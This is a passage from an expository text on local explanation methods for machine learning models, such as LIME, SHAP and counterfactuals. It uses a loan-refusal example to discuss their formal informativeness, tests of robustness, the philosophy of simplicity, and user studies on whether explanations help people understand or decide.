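Günther and colleagues ask only that an explanation tell people something about how the model behaves that they could not have worked out from the prediction. They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all cases only if it is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data.

They start with what the recipient knows beforehand, which they represent as a class $\mathcal{F}$ of functions that the model might be. The class might contain all decision trees, or all trees with at most three levels. Once the recipient learns the output $f(x_0)$ for their own case $x_0$, only some of these functions remain possible. Learning the explanation $\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)$ may exclude more:

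$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}: g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

$$\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}=\{g\in\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}: \mathcal{E}(g,x_0)=\mathcal{E}(f,x_0)\}$$

Excluding a few functions is not enough, because those that remain may still allow every pattern of behaviour. Günther and colleagues therefore imagine drawing a random sample $S$ of $n$ other cases and listing the sets of outputs that the remaining functions could give for them. The explanation is informative if it has some chance of shortening that list:

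$$\Pr_S\bigl(\mathcal{F}_{\text{explain}}|_S\subsetneq\mathcal{F}_{\text{predict}}|_S\bigr)>0$$

The notation $|_S$ restricts the functions to the sampled cases, and $\subsetneq$ means that the first set is a proper subset of the second. This condition is easy to meet, since learning something about a tiny region around $x_0$ is enough, as long as cases sometimes occur there.

The loan model passes easily if the applicant knows that it depends on only two yes-or-no factors. The prediction of 0.9 does not determine the other three scores. Suppose LIME then gives both factors a coefficient of 0.5, and the applicant knows that $q$ was 0.5. Because the coefficients are equal, the two scores with only one factor are equal. If that score is $s$ and the score with neither factor is $t$, each coefficient is $(0.9-s+0.5(s-t))/1.5$, which equals 0.5 only if $s+t=0.3$. Scores cannot be negative, so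 $s$ is at most 0.3, and the applicant can be certain that changing either factor alone would bring approval.

At the harsher bank, the coefficient of 0.3 implies that $s+t=0.9$. This also excludes many possible models, so the explanation is informative. But $s$ could be anything from 0 to 0.9, so the applicant still cannot tell whether one change would be enough. Günther and colleagues accept that an informative explanation may not be useful. They claim only that an uninformative one cannot support reliable conclusions about other cases.

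### Why a slope may say nothing about other cases

Their result about gradients shows how much the recipient's background knowledge matters. Suppose an applicant owes £30,000, the score is 0.9, and the explanation is that the score rises at that point by 0.04 per £1,000 of debt. The applicant will expect a lower score with less debt. But if the model could be any differentiable function (one that has a slope everywhere), they have no grounds for that expectation.

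To see why, take any differentiable function $g$ that gives this application a score of 0.9, whatever it does elsewhere, and any finite sample of other applications. One can give $g$ the required slope without changing its output for any application in the sample:

$$\tilde g(x)=g(x)+s\,(x-x_0)\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{x-x_0}{r}\right)$$

Here $s$ is the change in slope that $g$ needs, and $\varphi$ is a smooth bump that equals 1 at zero and vanishes at distances of 1 or more. The added term is zero at $x_0$, so the prediction stays at 0.9, while the slope there changes by $s$. The term is also zero beyond a distance $r$ from $x_0$, so if $r is smaller than the distance to the nearest application in the sample, all the other outputs stay the same. Every pattern of outputs that was possible before the explanation is therefore still possible after it.

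Limiting how steep the function can be does not help, since a slope within the limit can still change abruptly. Adding a limit on how fast the slope can change does help. If it can change by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, then

$$\bigl|f(x)-f(x_0)-f'(x_0)(x-x_0)\bigr|\le\frac{\beta}{2}(x-x_0)^2$$

Here $f'(x_0)$ is the slope at $x_0$. Suppose the bank guarantees that $\beta$ is at most 0.001, with debt measured in thousands of pounds. If the applicant pays off £12,000, the score estimated from the slope is 0.9 − 12 × 0.04 = 0.42. The error is at most 0.0005 × 144 = 0.072, so the score lies between 0.348 and 0.492. Both bounds are below 0.5, so the applicant knows that the bank would approve the loan. The applicant needs both the slope and the guarantee to conclude this.

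Günther and colleagues found the same pattern for other methods.

| Explanation | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | All differentiable functions, all polynomials | Functions with bounded gradient and curvature, polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients |
| SHAP | Decision trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
| Anchor that holds less than 100% of the time | Trees of any depth | Trees of limited depth |
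| Anchor that always holds | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth |
| A counterfactual that need not be the closest | Trees of any depth, continuous functions | Trees of limited depth |
| The closest counterfactual | None of the classes studied | Trees of any depth, continuous functions |

A recipient who is given an anchor that always holds knows the model's decision across a whole region. The same is true of the closest counterfactual, because every application nearer to the original must get the original decision. But practical search methods are not guaranteed to find the closest counterfactual, and without that guarantee the recipient learns the decision only for the counterfactual itself.

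The result for SHAP is more surprising, because SHAP uses applications far from the case. It depends on the model's average output and on the model's outputs for applications that share at least one exact value with the applicant. Yet a sufficiently deep tree can give any outputs to a sample of other applications, using branches so narrow that the SHAP shares don't change. Collecting more explanations does not help either, because Günther and colleagues proved that where one explanation is uninformative, any finite number of them is too.

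### How far the result reaches

The theorems do not directly cover tabular LIME in its default form, because its coefficients are averages over wide ranges rather than slopes at a point. The argument probably extends to it, because one could change a complicated model's outputs in tiny regions around any finite set of applications with almost no effect on those averages, then adjust its outputs elsewhere to cancel the remaining effect.

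The negative results concern tabular data and function classes of unlimited complexity. A bank's actual model is a single function of finite complexity, and the theorems don't imply that it behaves wildly between one applicant and the next. They show that an applicant who has been told nothing about the model's complexity can't rule that out. The theorems also cover only what recipients can conclude with certainty. Many strange functions may be possible but very unlikely, and Günther and colleagues leave the question of what recipients could conclude with high probability to future work. They still consider local explanations useful as a rough guide for exploring data or looking for bugs.

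The positive results are also weaker than they may sound, because the definition does not measure how much an explanation reveals. A tree with 20 levels has limited depth, so SHAP counts as informative for it. But such a tree can have over a million end points, and the proof relies on a sample with more cases than the tree has end points, so a person with only a handful of applications in mind may learn nothing about them from the explanation.

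An explanation should therefore come with a statement about the model's stability. For example, the bank could tell the applicant that it would approve any application identical to theirs except for a debt below £18,000. That would be an anchor for approval that always holds, and it would be informative however complicated the model is for other applications.

### How to test an explanation

Before testing an explanation, someone has to decide whether it should describe only the model's calculation or also how the columns vary together in real data. Suppose a model uses the monthly repayment and ignores the size of the loan. If LIME varies the two columns separately, it gives loan size a weight of zero, which is true of the model's calculation. A method that keeps realistic combinations would give loan size a positive weight, because larger loans come with larger repayments and therefore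 higher scores. An auditor checking whether the model uses a forbidden column needs the separate variation. A researcher who wants to know which borrowers run into difficulty needs the realistic combinations, and also has to check that the model is right about borrowers. Statisticians who argue over which method measures importance correctly may be asking different questions.

The philosopher of science Deborah Mayo holds that passing a test supports a claim only if the test is severe, meaning that it would probably have shown the claim to be false if it were. Checking for a high R² is not a severe test of what an applicant concludes from a surrogate. The loan surrogate, for example, has an R² of 0.86 but would get both single changes wrong if the bank's threshold were 0.3. Running the bank's model on the two changed applications would be a severe test, because it would certainly expose the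 mistake. For claims about many cases, a tester could repeat LIME with new samples and several widths and report how often the conclusion changes. LIME's usual bar chart doesn't include the results of either test.

Often nobody knows the correct explanation, so testers cannot compare LIME's answer with it. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge propose checking consistency instead, with two criteria. Explanation method robustness applies to a single method, which should give similar explanations for similar cases and different explanations for different ones:

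$$d'(z_i,z_j)<\varepsilon\;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)<\delta$$

$$d'(z_i,z_j)>\varepsilon'\;\Rightarrow\; d\bigl(X(z_i),X(z_j)\bigr)>\delta'$$

Here $z_i$ is a case together with the model's output for it, $X(z_i)$ is the explanation, and $d'$ and $d$ measure the distance between cases and between explanations. The user sets the four tolerances to suit the context. Different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, so a weaker version of the criterion requires only that such overlaps be rare. Schuster and Boge apply the same criterion to whole models, which means that different models should get different explanations.

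Schuster and Boge's other criterion, explanatory robustness, is that several methods with the same goal should agree when applied to the same case, but not when the cases differ. They want each method to pass the first criterion before anyone compares it with others, because unreliable methods may agree by chance.

Tabular LIME fails the first criterion because the people who owe £24,900 and £25,100 have nearly the same score but get coefficients of opposite sign. SHAP fails the version of the criterion for whole models because it gives the same shares at both banks. Schuster and Boge cite a comparison in which no method gave fully consistent explanations for similar cases, though gradient-based methods did better than model-agnostic ones.

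The requirement that methods share a goal must be read strictly. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and SHAP both explain an individual decision, but they measure the effects of different changes to the application, so their disagreement over 0.7 and 0.4 isn't evidence against either. Agreement can also mislead, since LIME with equal weights and SHAP agree at both banks, yet neither distinguishes between the banks.

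Schuster and Boge concede that consistency does not guarantee correctness, and that nobody has yet established how closely the two are related. They treat their criteria as necessary conditions, so failing them is a good reason to distrust a method. The people who provide explanations can also manipulate them, so a test is more credible when someone independent of the bank carries it out.

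## Whether simplicity makes explanations easier to understand

An accurate surrogate does not help an applicant who cannot understand it. LIME uses the limit K to keep explanations short, on the assumption that people find shorter explanations easier to understand. Whether they do depends partly on what counts as simple, because an explanation can be simple in one respect and complicated in another.

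### What "simple" can mean

An explanation can be simple because it names few features, takes the form of a shallow decision tree, involves a short calculation, uses familiar terms, or cites few causes. These kinds of simplicity often conflict.

Suppose the bank defines a new feature, "strained", which is 1 for anyone with both high debt and a short job history and 0 for everyone else. With the same weights as before, the best surrogate that uses only this feature is

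$$g=0.18+0.72\cdot\text{strained}$$

The surrogate that uses only "strained" has a total error of 0.002, compared with 0.04 for the one that uses debt and job history separately and 0.165 for the one that uses only debt. By LIME's count, it is also simpler than the two-factor surrogate. But an applicant who reads "strained: 0.72" learns nothing until someone defines "strained", and the definition has to include both debt and job history.

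Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, replaces many features with a few new ones, each a weighted sum of the originals. *Explainability in Human-Agent Systems* (2019) suggests that people could understand an explanation based on these new features, especially if there are few of them and each combines few of the original ones. Otherwise, a short formula may depend mainly on a blend of debt, age, rent and postcode that nobody can name. The same survey mentions a project that cut nearly 200 features to three before training a neural network. Even with three features, the network's calculation may be too long for anyone to follow.

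Which explanation is simpler can depend on whether we count causes or features. If an illness made the applicant lose their old job and go into debt, mentioning it lengthens the explanation from two items to three, but gives the other two a single cause. LIME could not add the illness because the bank's model does not have it as an input.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity* draws a similar distinction between elegance, which concerns the number and conciseness of a theory's basic principles, and parsimony, which concerns how many kinds of things must exist for the theory to be true. The surrogate with "strained" has a more concise formula, but it adds a new kind of thing. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* covers six approaches to measuring simplicity and discusses whether simplicity is a single concept.

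### Comparing a tree with a sum

Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of a decision tree by its depth and that of a linear model by its number of nonzero weights. For the loan, a tree that checks debt and then job history has a depth of two, and the linear surrogate has two weights, but these equal numbers measure different things. A tree of depth six can contain 63 questions, although a person following one application answers only six of them. A linear model with six features has six weights, and a person needs all of them to work out any score. The tree may therefore be easier to follow for one application but much harder to understand as a whole than the linear model.

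LIME's formula does not specify how many levels of a decision tree are as hard to understand as one weight in a linear model, so someone would have to decide this before using LIME to choose between the two.

*Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root* mentions several measures of simplicity from computer science, including Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given result. But a short program can still be hard for people to run in their heads. For example, a few lines of code can multiply two 40-digit numbers, which hardly anyone can do mentally.

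Another option is to measure people's mistakes, as Watson and Floridi do when they define complexity by how badly the inquirer predicts the surrogate. This works for explanations in any format, but the results may depend on the task. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) cites a study by Huysmans and colleagues in which people judging credit applications preferred decision tables to other formats and were more accurate with them, and one by Subramanian and colleagues in which people preferred trees to tables in games.

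### Translating technical features into readable ones

According to Renftle and colleagues, the two main challenges for explanation algorithms are approximating the model and translating its features into terms that people can interpret. They require the translation itself to be simple. Otherwise an explanation could have few terms but leave all the difficulty in their definitions, as "strained" does on a small scale.

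Image classifications are hard to explain because the classifier computes with the colour values of individual pixels, which mean nothing to a reader one at a time. LIME's explanations use patches of the image instead. When Ribeiro and colleagues explained the Inception network's top three guesses for a photograph, they limited each explanation to 10 patches (K = 10) and greyed out the rest of the image. They found the highlighted areas quite natural.

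However, an image patch has no name, so the viewer has to decide what it shows. If the patch covers a dog's ear, the classifier may have responded to the ear's shape, its colour or the texture of the fur, and the explanation does not show which. Another viewer may interpret the same patch differently. Words are easier in this respect because "refund" is the same word in every email, whereas a patch in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

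The effect of K also depends on the size of the patches. Large patches keep the list short, but one of them may contain both the ear and part of the sofa behind it. Small patches separate the two, but ten of them may cover only a small part of the dog. Two explanations with K = 10 can therefore differ greatly in how much of the image they show and how easy they are to interpret.

### Truth, understanding or taste

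Even if we agree on how to measure simplicity, we still have to ask why anyone should want a simple explanation. Sober (1998), in *Simplicity (in scientific theories)*, thinks simple theories have obvious practical and aesthetic appeal, and that the puzzle is how simplicity could be a guide to truth. Sober (2026), in *Ockham’s Razor*, treats the razor as a variety of principles and asks when and why they hold.

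In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) gives two reasons people have offered for linking simplicity with truth. Newton thought nature itself is simple. Modern statisticians argue that a complex hypothesis can fit the noise in a data set and so predict new data badly.

Neither reason gives much support for preferring a simple surrogate. A surrogate usually describes a complicated model, so an accurate description may not be short. The bank's model also always gives the same score for the same application, so its outputs contain no noise. A surrogate with many features could still fit the quirks of a small sample of altered copies, but LIME can usually generate more copies. A complicated model may behave simply near one application, but the evidence for that would be how well a simple surrogate fits there. The shortness of the explanation isn't further evidence.

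A better reason to keep a surrogate simple is that people have limited minds and simplicity can help them understand it. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, argue that scientific understanding requires intelligible theories, and that which theories are intelligible depends on context and can change over time. According to a review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* of de Regt's later book on the idea, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, intelligibility is the value scientists attribute to the qualities that make a theory easier for them to use. These qualities include simplicity, familiarity, scope and being easy to visualize, and which of them matter depends on the scientists' skills.

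De Regt also proposes a test by which a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without exact calculation. An applicant who sees LIME's two bars can tell at a glance that less debt would lower the score, but has to subtract to find out whether it would fall far enough. The rule "this bank refuses only people with both high debt and a short job history" makes the answer obvious, so it is more intelligible to this applicant than the bars, although both mention two features. The test was meant for physics and gives only a sufficient condition, so failing it does not prove that the bars are unintelligible.

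de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, holds that the crucial condition for understanding is intelligibility rather than truth, which leaves room for idealized models. De Regt still requires explanations to fit the evidence and to be consistent. The reviewer objects that a made-up story could meet these conditions too. A surrogate that fits LIME's own samples and reads well could be such a story.

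People may also simply like short explanations, whether or not they understand them better. Experiments can help separate liking from understanding if they measure what people can do with an explanation as well as which one they choose.

### How strongly people prefer fewer causes

Lombrozo studied which explanations people choose by having participants read about an alien with two symptoms. One disease always caused both symptoms, while two others caused one each. When participants had no information about how common the diseases were, 96% of those asked chose the single disease as the most satisfying explanation. Some justified this choice by calling the explanation "prettier", but 39% said it was more probable.

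To separate simplicity from probability, Lombrozo then told 144 students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In one version, 50 had the disease that causes both symptoms, 250 had the second disease and 220 had the third. If the diseases are independent, about 73 aliens should have both the second and third, so the two-disease explanation is more probable, but 61% of students chose the single disease. When the two-disease explanation was ten times as probable, 39% still chose the single disease.

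Across all eight versions, the choices roughly followed this pattern:

$$\frac{\Pr(\text{choose one disease})}{\Pr(\text{choose two diseases})}\approx 4\times\frac{P(\text{one disease})}{P(\text{two diseases})}$$

If the two-disease explanation is twice as probable, the predicted odds of choosing the single disease are 4 × ½ = 2, so two thirds of people should choose it, and 67% did. A complex explanation therefore had to be about four times as probable as the simple one before people were equally likely to choose either. This estimate is rough, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.3 to 6.

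The preference could also distort what people remembered. In a third experiment, 108 people saw pictures of individual aliens instead of totals. In one version, about 7% of the aliens had the disease that causes both symptoms. People who chose the two-disease explanation estimated 8% on average, and those who chose the single disease estimated 19%. Lombrozo thinks the choice probably led to the overestimate. If something similar happens with surrogates, an applicant who accepts "your debt was too high" may come to think that debt matters more than it does.

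The preference for simpler explanations weakened when people did not have to work out the probabilities. In the version where 61% had chosen the single disease, only 17% chose it when Lombrozo stated how many aliens had each pair of diseases. When she asked for the "most likely" explanation without giving these numbers, 46% chose it, a drop that was not statistically significant. Neuroscience News' *Why We’re Wired to Love Simple Solutions* reports that in experiments with 2,820 people, the preference for simple causes also often shrank or reversed when people received statistics.

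### When people prefer more causes

People can prefer explanations that give more reasons when the question is an everyday one. In one study, people rated answers to six puzzles, such as why China's population kept growing under the one-child policy. Each answer gave one of two sets of reasons or combined both. Of 90 people, 75 rated the combined answers higher on average. Combined answers did not score lower than the separate sets even when they gave more reasons than people had said they wanted.

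Zemla (2023) offers an explanation based on five experiments. People often judge rival explanations by how likely they are to be correct, but they judge differently when the explanations describe mechanisms, meaning how a cause brings about its effect, because more causes then give a fuller account. This does not suggest that people would welcome longer LIME lists. A bar labelled "short job history" describes no mechanism, so ten more bars like it would give the applicant more items but no account of how they work.

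The preference for simple explanations also depends on causal structure. In *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, 544 adults compared a simple and a complex explanation. They preferred the simple one most strongly when either one cause or two could explain two separate effects, as in Lombrozo's alien cases. The preference was modest when two causes together produced a single effect, and it reversed under a third structure. The loan refusal has the second structure, since high debt and a short job history produced it together. Lombrozo's factor of four may therefore overstate how much an applicant would resist hearing both reasons.

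*Simplicity and complexity preferences in causal explanation* reconciles some of these findings. People seem to treat simplicity as a sign that an explanation was probable to begin with, and complexity as a sign that it fits the evidence well. Both cues can mislead someone reading a surrogate, because a short list can look more probable than it is and a long one can look more accurate than it is. Only comparing the surrogate with the model would show whether either impression is right.

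### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

Lage and colleagues measured what people could do with explanations written as sets of if-then rules, like those a surrogate might contain. The rules described which meals or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants could not rely on what they already knew. Participants used the rules to predict a recommendation, check one, or decide whether changing one fact about the alien would affect whether a recommendation was right.

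The researchers recruited 150 people online for each of six experiments and kept the 52 to 70 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long. They varied the number of lines, the length of each line's output, the number of new concepts and how often the same terms recurred. A new concept was a combination of conditions that appeared repeatedly. In some rule sets the researchers named the combination and defined it separately, and in others they wrote it out in full each time. The table shows how much each change added to the time people took to answer correctly.

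| Change | Extra seconds, meals | Extra seconds, medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each output | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| Naming and defining concepts separately instead of writing them out | 7.9 | 13.0 |
| One more repetition of the terms | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts clearly slowed people down in both settings. Length had smaller effects, which met a strict threshold for statistical significance in only one setting. Repetition had no significant effect in either.

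These results count against the surrogate with "strained". It saves one term by introducing a concept that the reader has to look up, and in these experiments a new concept slowed people down several times as much as a new line. People were also faster when a combination was written out in the rules than when it was given a name, although naming made each line shorter. Lage and colleagues suspect that separate definitions made the rules harder to scan.

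Familiar concepts may be easier to understand than the arbitrary ones used in the experiments. The psychologist George Miller argued in 1956 that people can hold about seven items in working memory, but an item can be a whole group. Lage and colleagues give the example of CIAFBINSA, which is easier to remember as CIA, FBI and NSA, but only for people who know the three agencies. Similarly, a term such as "first-time buyer" might take an applicant very little effort to understand.

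None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants knew that accuracy mattered most, so they may have taken longer over harder rules to avoid mistakes. The experiments therefore show that complexity slows readers down, but not that it makes careful readers misunderstand. An applicant who skims a letter from the bank might make mistakes that these participants avoided.

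The task strongly affected how hard an explanation was to use. In the experiments on length, people took 14 to 21 seconds longer to answer questions about the effect of changing a fact than to predict a recommendation, and they made more mistakes. A refused applicant usually has this kind of question, so answering it directly could save them more effort than removing a few lines from the explanation.

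### Two features or eight

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) varied the number of features in a linear model, the format LIME uses. In four experiments with 3,800 people, participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. The model used either eight features or only two, the number of bathrooms and the floor area. Some participants saw its weights, and others saw only its predictions. The researchers chose the apartments and models so that nearly all the predictions were the same in every group and only the presentation differed.

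In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output. This supports the idea that sparsity improves simulatability. But these participants did not follow the model's predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, although following the model would have made their estimates more accurate. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the national average, gave the same results.

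People who saw all eight weights were less accurate than the other groups, including those who saw no weights, at predicting the model's output and estimating prices. The researchers had not planned this comparison, but the result appeared in both experiments. Showing the weights seemed to hurt when there were eight, although it helped when there were two.

The number of features may be only part of the reason. The larger model gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms, to compensate for counting bedrooms and bathrooms separately. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that participants may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. One weight whose sign seems wrong could make a model harder to understand than several unsurprising weights would.

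The experiments also tested whether people noticed when the model was badly wrong. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it priced this apartment $700,000 above one of the same size with a single bathroom. People who could see that weight stayed closer to the inflated price than people who saw only the prediction, even though seeing it might have helped them spot the problem.

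In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model, and this difference disappeared. The researchers suspected that the displayed numbers had distracted people from the apartment itself. They tested this with 800 more people, using only the two-feature model. Without a warning, those who saw the weights again stayed closer to the model's inflated prices. When a message pointed out the unusual combination of rooms, showing the weights no longer made a significant difference.

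Even a two-feature explanation can therefore distract people from the details of a case. A bank employee reviewing a refusal might check that the bars for debt and job history look reasonable and overlook a mistyped income. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest flagging unusual cases, asking people for their own judgement first, and hiding a model's workings until someone asks to see them. Participants in the experiments saw the actual model, whereas someone reading a surrogate also has to allow for the surrogate's errors. The experiments tested laypeople on one kind of prediction, so loan officers might respond differently.

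### Whether a fixed K is defensible

Some limit on length is reasonable, since people coped badly with eight visible weights and a list of a hundred would be worse. But these experiments do not support any particular value of K. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues compared only two features with eight, and Lage and colleagues estimated how much difficulty each line adds on average but did not find a length at which people stop coping.

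A fixed K is much harder to defend as a criterion of interpretability. It counts "debt" and "strained" as equally easy to understand, and it ignores what the reader loses when a feature is dropped. In Lage's experiments, an extra line of rules added about a second. If a second bar adds about as much time for an applicant, cutting the loan explanation from two features to one saves very little time, and the applicant never learns that a longer job history would have been enough.

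Ribeiro and colleagues leave varying K, the number of features in an explanation, from case to case to future work. A bank could choose the smallest K at which the omitted features do not affect the answer to the applicant's question. It could then ask people with no technical training to predict what the model would do, using the explanation. If they fail because the list is too long, the bank should look for more familiar terms or replace the weights with a rule, since deleting a feature that matters would only hide the problem.

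## What people can do with local explanations

Asking people to predict what a model will do is one of several ways to test an explanation on its users. In 2017, the computer scientists Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim sorted tests of interpretability into three levels. At the most realistic level, people use the explanations in their actual jobs, such as loan officers handling real applications. These tests are slow and expensive, so researchers often use the second level, where people do a simplified task, such as guessing whether a model will refuse an invented applicant. The third level involves no people, and a program measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of features in an explanation.

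LIME's limit K and the simulated users in its first tests are both proxies of this kind. Doshi-Velez and Kim think proxies are most appropriate after tests with people have shown that the proxies work.

Tests with people usually measure one of four abilities.

| Ability | Task in the loan example |
|---|---|
| Predicting a new case | After seeing some explained decisions, say whether the bank will refuse another applicant |
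| Predicting the effect of a change | Say whether the bank would still refuse this applicant if they paid off their debt |
| Catching errors | Notice that the model relies on something irrelevant, or that the recorded debt is wrong |
| Deciding better | As a loan officer, lend to more people who will repay and fewer who won't |

A person can have one of these abilities without the others. A loan officer who copies every recommendation of an accurate model will decide well without understanding it. Officers may also understand a bad model perfectly and still lend to the wrong people. The refused applicant mainly needs to predict the effect of a change, which Woodward's account of explanation also requires.

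### Why feeling informed is a poor measure

Asking people whether they liked or understood an explanation is easier than testing what they can do with it, but people are often wrong about how much they understand. Psychologists call one such error the illusion of explanatory depth. People think they know how a zip or a toilet works, then lower their estimate of how well they understand it when asked to explain it step by step.

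In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues looked for the same illusion in users of local explanations. They ran supervised sessions with 40 people and an online study with 107 more, all without technical training. Participants tried to work out how the model behaved in general from a spreadsheet-like display of SHAP shares for individual predictions. They became less confident that they understood the model once the researchers examined their understanding.

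This supports both the warning by Babic and colleagues that surrogates produce "ersatz understanding" and the pragmatic view. If a bank asked its customers only whether the two bars in its letter were clear, most might say yes, including those who would later misjudge what they had to change.

### Early experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people in three experiments. Two of them used the classifier that sorted posts about Christianity and atheism partly by irrelevant words such as "Posting". The researchers made a second version by removing many of the misleading words from the training data. The original classifier was more accurate on held-out posts from the same source (94.0% against 88.6%) but much less accurate on 1,638 web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%).

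Online workers who were not machine learning experts saw explanations from both classifiers side by side and chose the one they expected to do better in the real world. Each of the four conditions had 100 participants. People did best with LIME explanations of a varied set of posts that an algorithm had picked. They also did well with the greedy method, which lists influential words without weights, so much of the benefit may have come from simply seeing the words rather than from the accuracy of a surrogate.

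In another experiment, ten workers marked words they thought the worse classifier should ignore. The researchers retrained it once for each worker, showed each new classifier to five more people, and repeated the process, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Accuracy on the web pages rose considerably. Each person spent 3.6 minutes on average, so the three rounds of cleaning behind each final classifier took less than 11 minutes of work.

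In the best-known experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier called an animal a wolf if the picture had snow or a light background at the bottom. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart, and answered again after seeing LIME's explanations of the same photographs.

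| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

These experiments are good evidence that a simple, locally accurate surrogate is enough, at least when the task is to catch an obvious fault. The husky experiment had no comparison group, though, and some students might have spotted the snow by looking at the two mistakes again. Since the classifier was bad, any explanation that made people suspicious would also have looked successful, and we can't tell whether the students would have kept their trust in a good classifier. Faults may also be harder to notice in other cases, since a refused applicant who sees "debt" and "job history" is not looking at anything as odd as snow.

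Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal ran a more controlled test in 2020. Participants predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing explanations, either for film reviews or for tabular data about people's incomes. Hase and Bansal compared LIME, anchors, two other methods and a combination of all four. When people predicted outputs for new cases, they saw explanations only of other cases, because an explanation of the case itself can reveal the model's output. In a separate test, people saw one explained case and predicted the output for an altered version of it.

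LIME improved people's predictions for the tabular data by about 11 percentage points. A method that shows similar examples helped people predict the effects of changes. There was no clear evidence that anything else helped, including LIME on text. The LIME result on tabular data gives the surrogate view some support for data like a loan application. But an explanation's logical properties alone may not show whether it helps people, since anchors come close to meeting one of Sullivan's rules for a good idealization but did not clearly help. Participants' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped them.

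Even experts can trust explanations too readily. Also in 2020, Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two explanation tools, SHAP and a readable additive model, and surveyed 197 more. The researchers had planted common faults in a dataset about incomes. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The charts then showed a jump in predicted income at 38. One participant did not know the reason for the jump but accepted it because the explanation showed it.

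Few of the data scientists could accurately describe what the charts showed, and many trusted the tools too much. Páez thinks local methods help developers more than other people, but these developers often misused them. The result is also a problem for Rudin's proposal, because half of the comparison involved a model that people can read directly, and people still misread its explanation even though it was exact. Sullivan's requirement that users understand an explanation's purpose and limits seems to apply to readable models too.

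### Whether explanations improve decisions

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments on decisions made with AI, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It expresses each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average performances divided by how much individual results vary. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Providing explanations made no significant difference.

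The outcome of combining people with AI depended on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks from a study by Cabrera and colleagues in which the AI was right 73% of the time. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI. People detecting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's 73%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

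On average, explanations seem to help very little with that judgement, though they ought to help, since a bad reason is a sign of a bad recommendation. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People given AI advice with explanations did better than people with no support (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given AI advice alone (7,706 participants). Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller.

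Haag also compared explanations that list features, counterfactual explanations and explanations by example, and found no significant difference between them. This gives no support to the idea that counterfactuals are better in general. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) found, in an experiment on loan decisions, that participants' understanding of the explanations was lower with counterfactuals than with lists of features. The study discusses this result alongside participants' subjective views, so it may partly reflect how well people felt they understood.

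These results weaken the case for the contrastive view less than the case for the format its proponents favour. The participants were helping to make decisions, whereas the view concerns people who question a decision already made. Few of the experiments put anyone in the position of the refused applicant.

### When explanations do help

Explanations can help in some experiments and do harm in others even when their average effect is near zero. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, Genc, Ahsen and Zhang (2025) asked 4,302 online workers to classify radiology reports as normal or abnormal. They randomly assigned participants to work without AI, with its prediction, or with its prediction and an explanation. The explanations improved performance.

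*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* reports a different result for clinicians who used ultrasound images to estimate how far a pregnancy had advanced. Seeing the model's estimate reduced their average error from 23.5 days to 15.7, and adding explanations did not significantly reduce it further. The model's own average error was 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have been more accurate on average if they had copied it. Some clinicians improved with explanations and others got worse. Those who improved tended to say the explanations were helpful, which differs from what Hase and Bansal found. People may sometimes be able to tell whether explanations help them, even if their ratings are too unreliable to replace a test.

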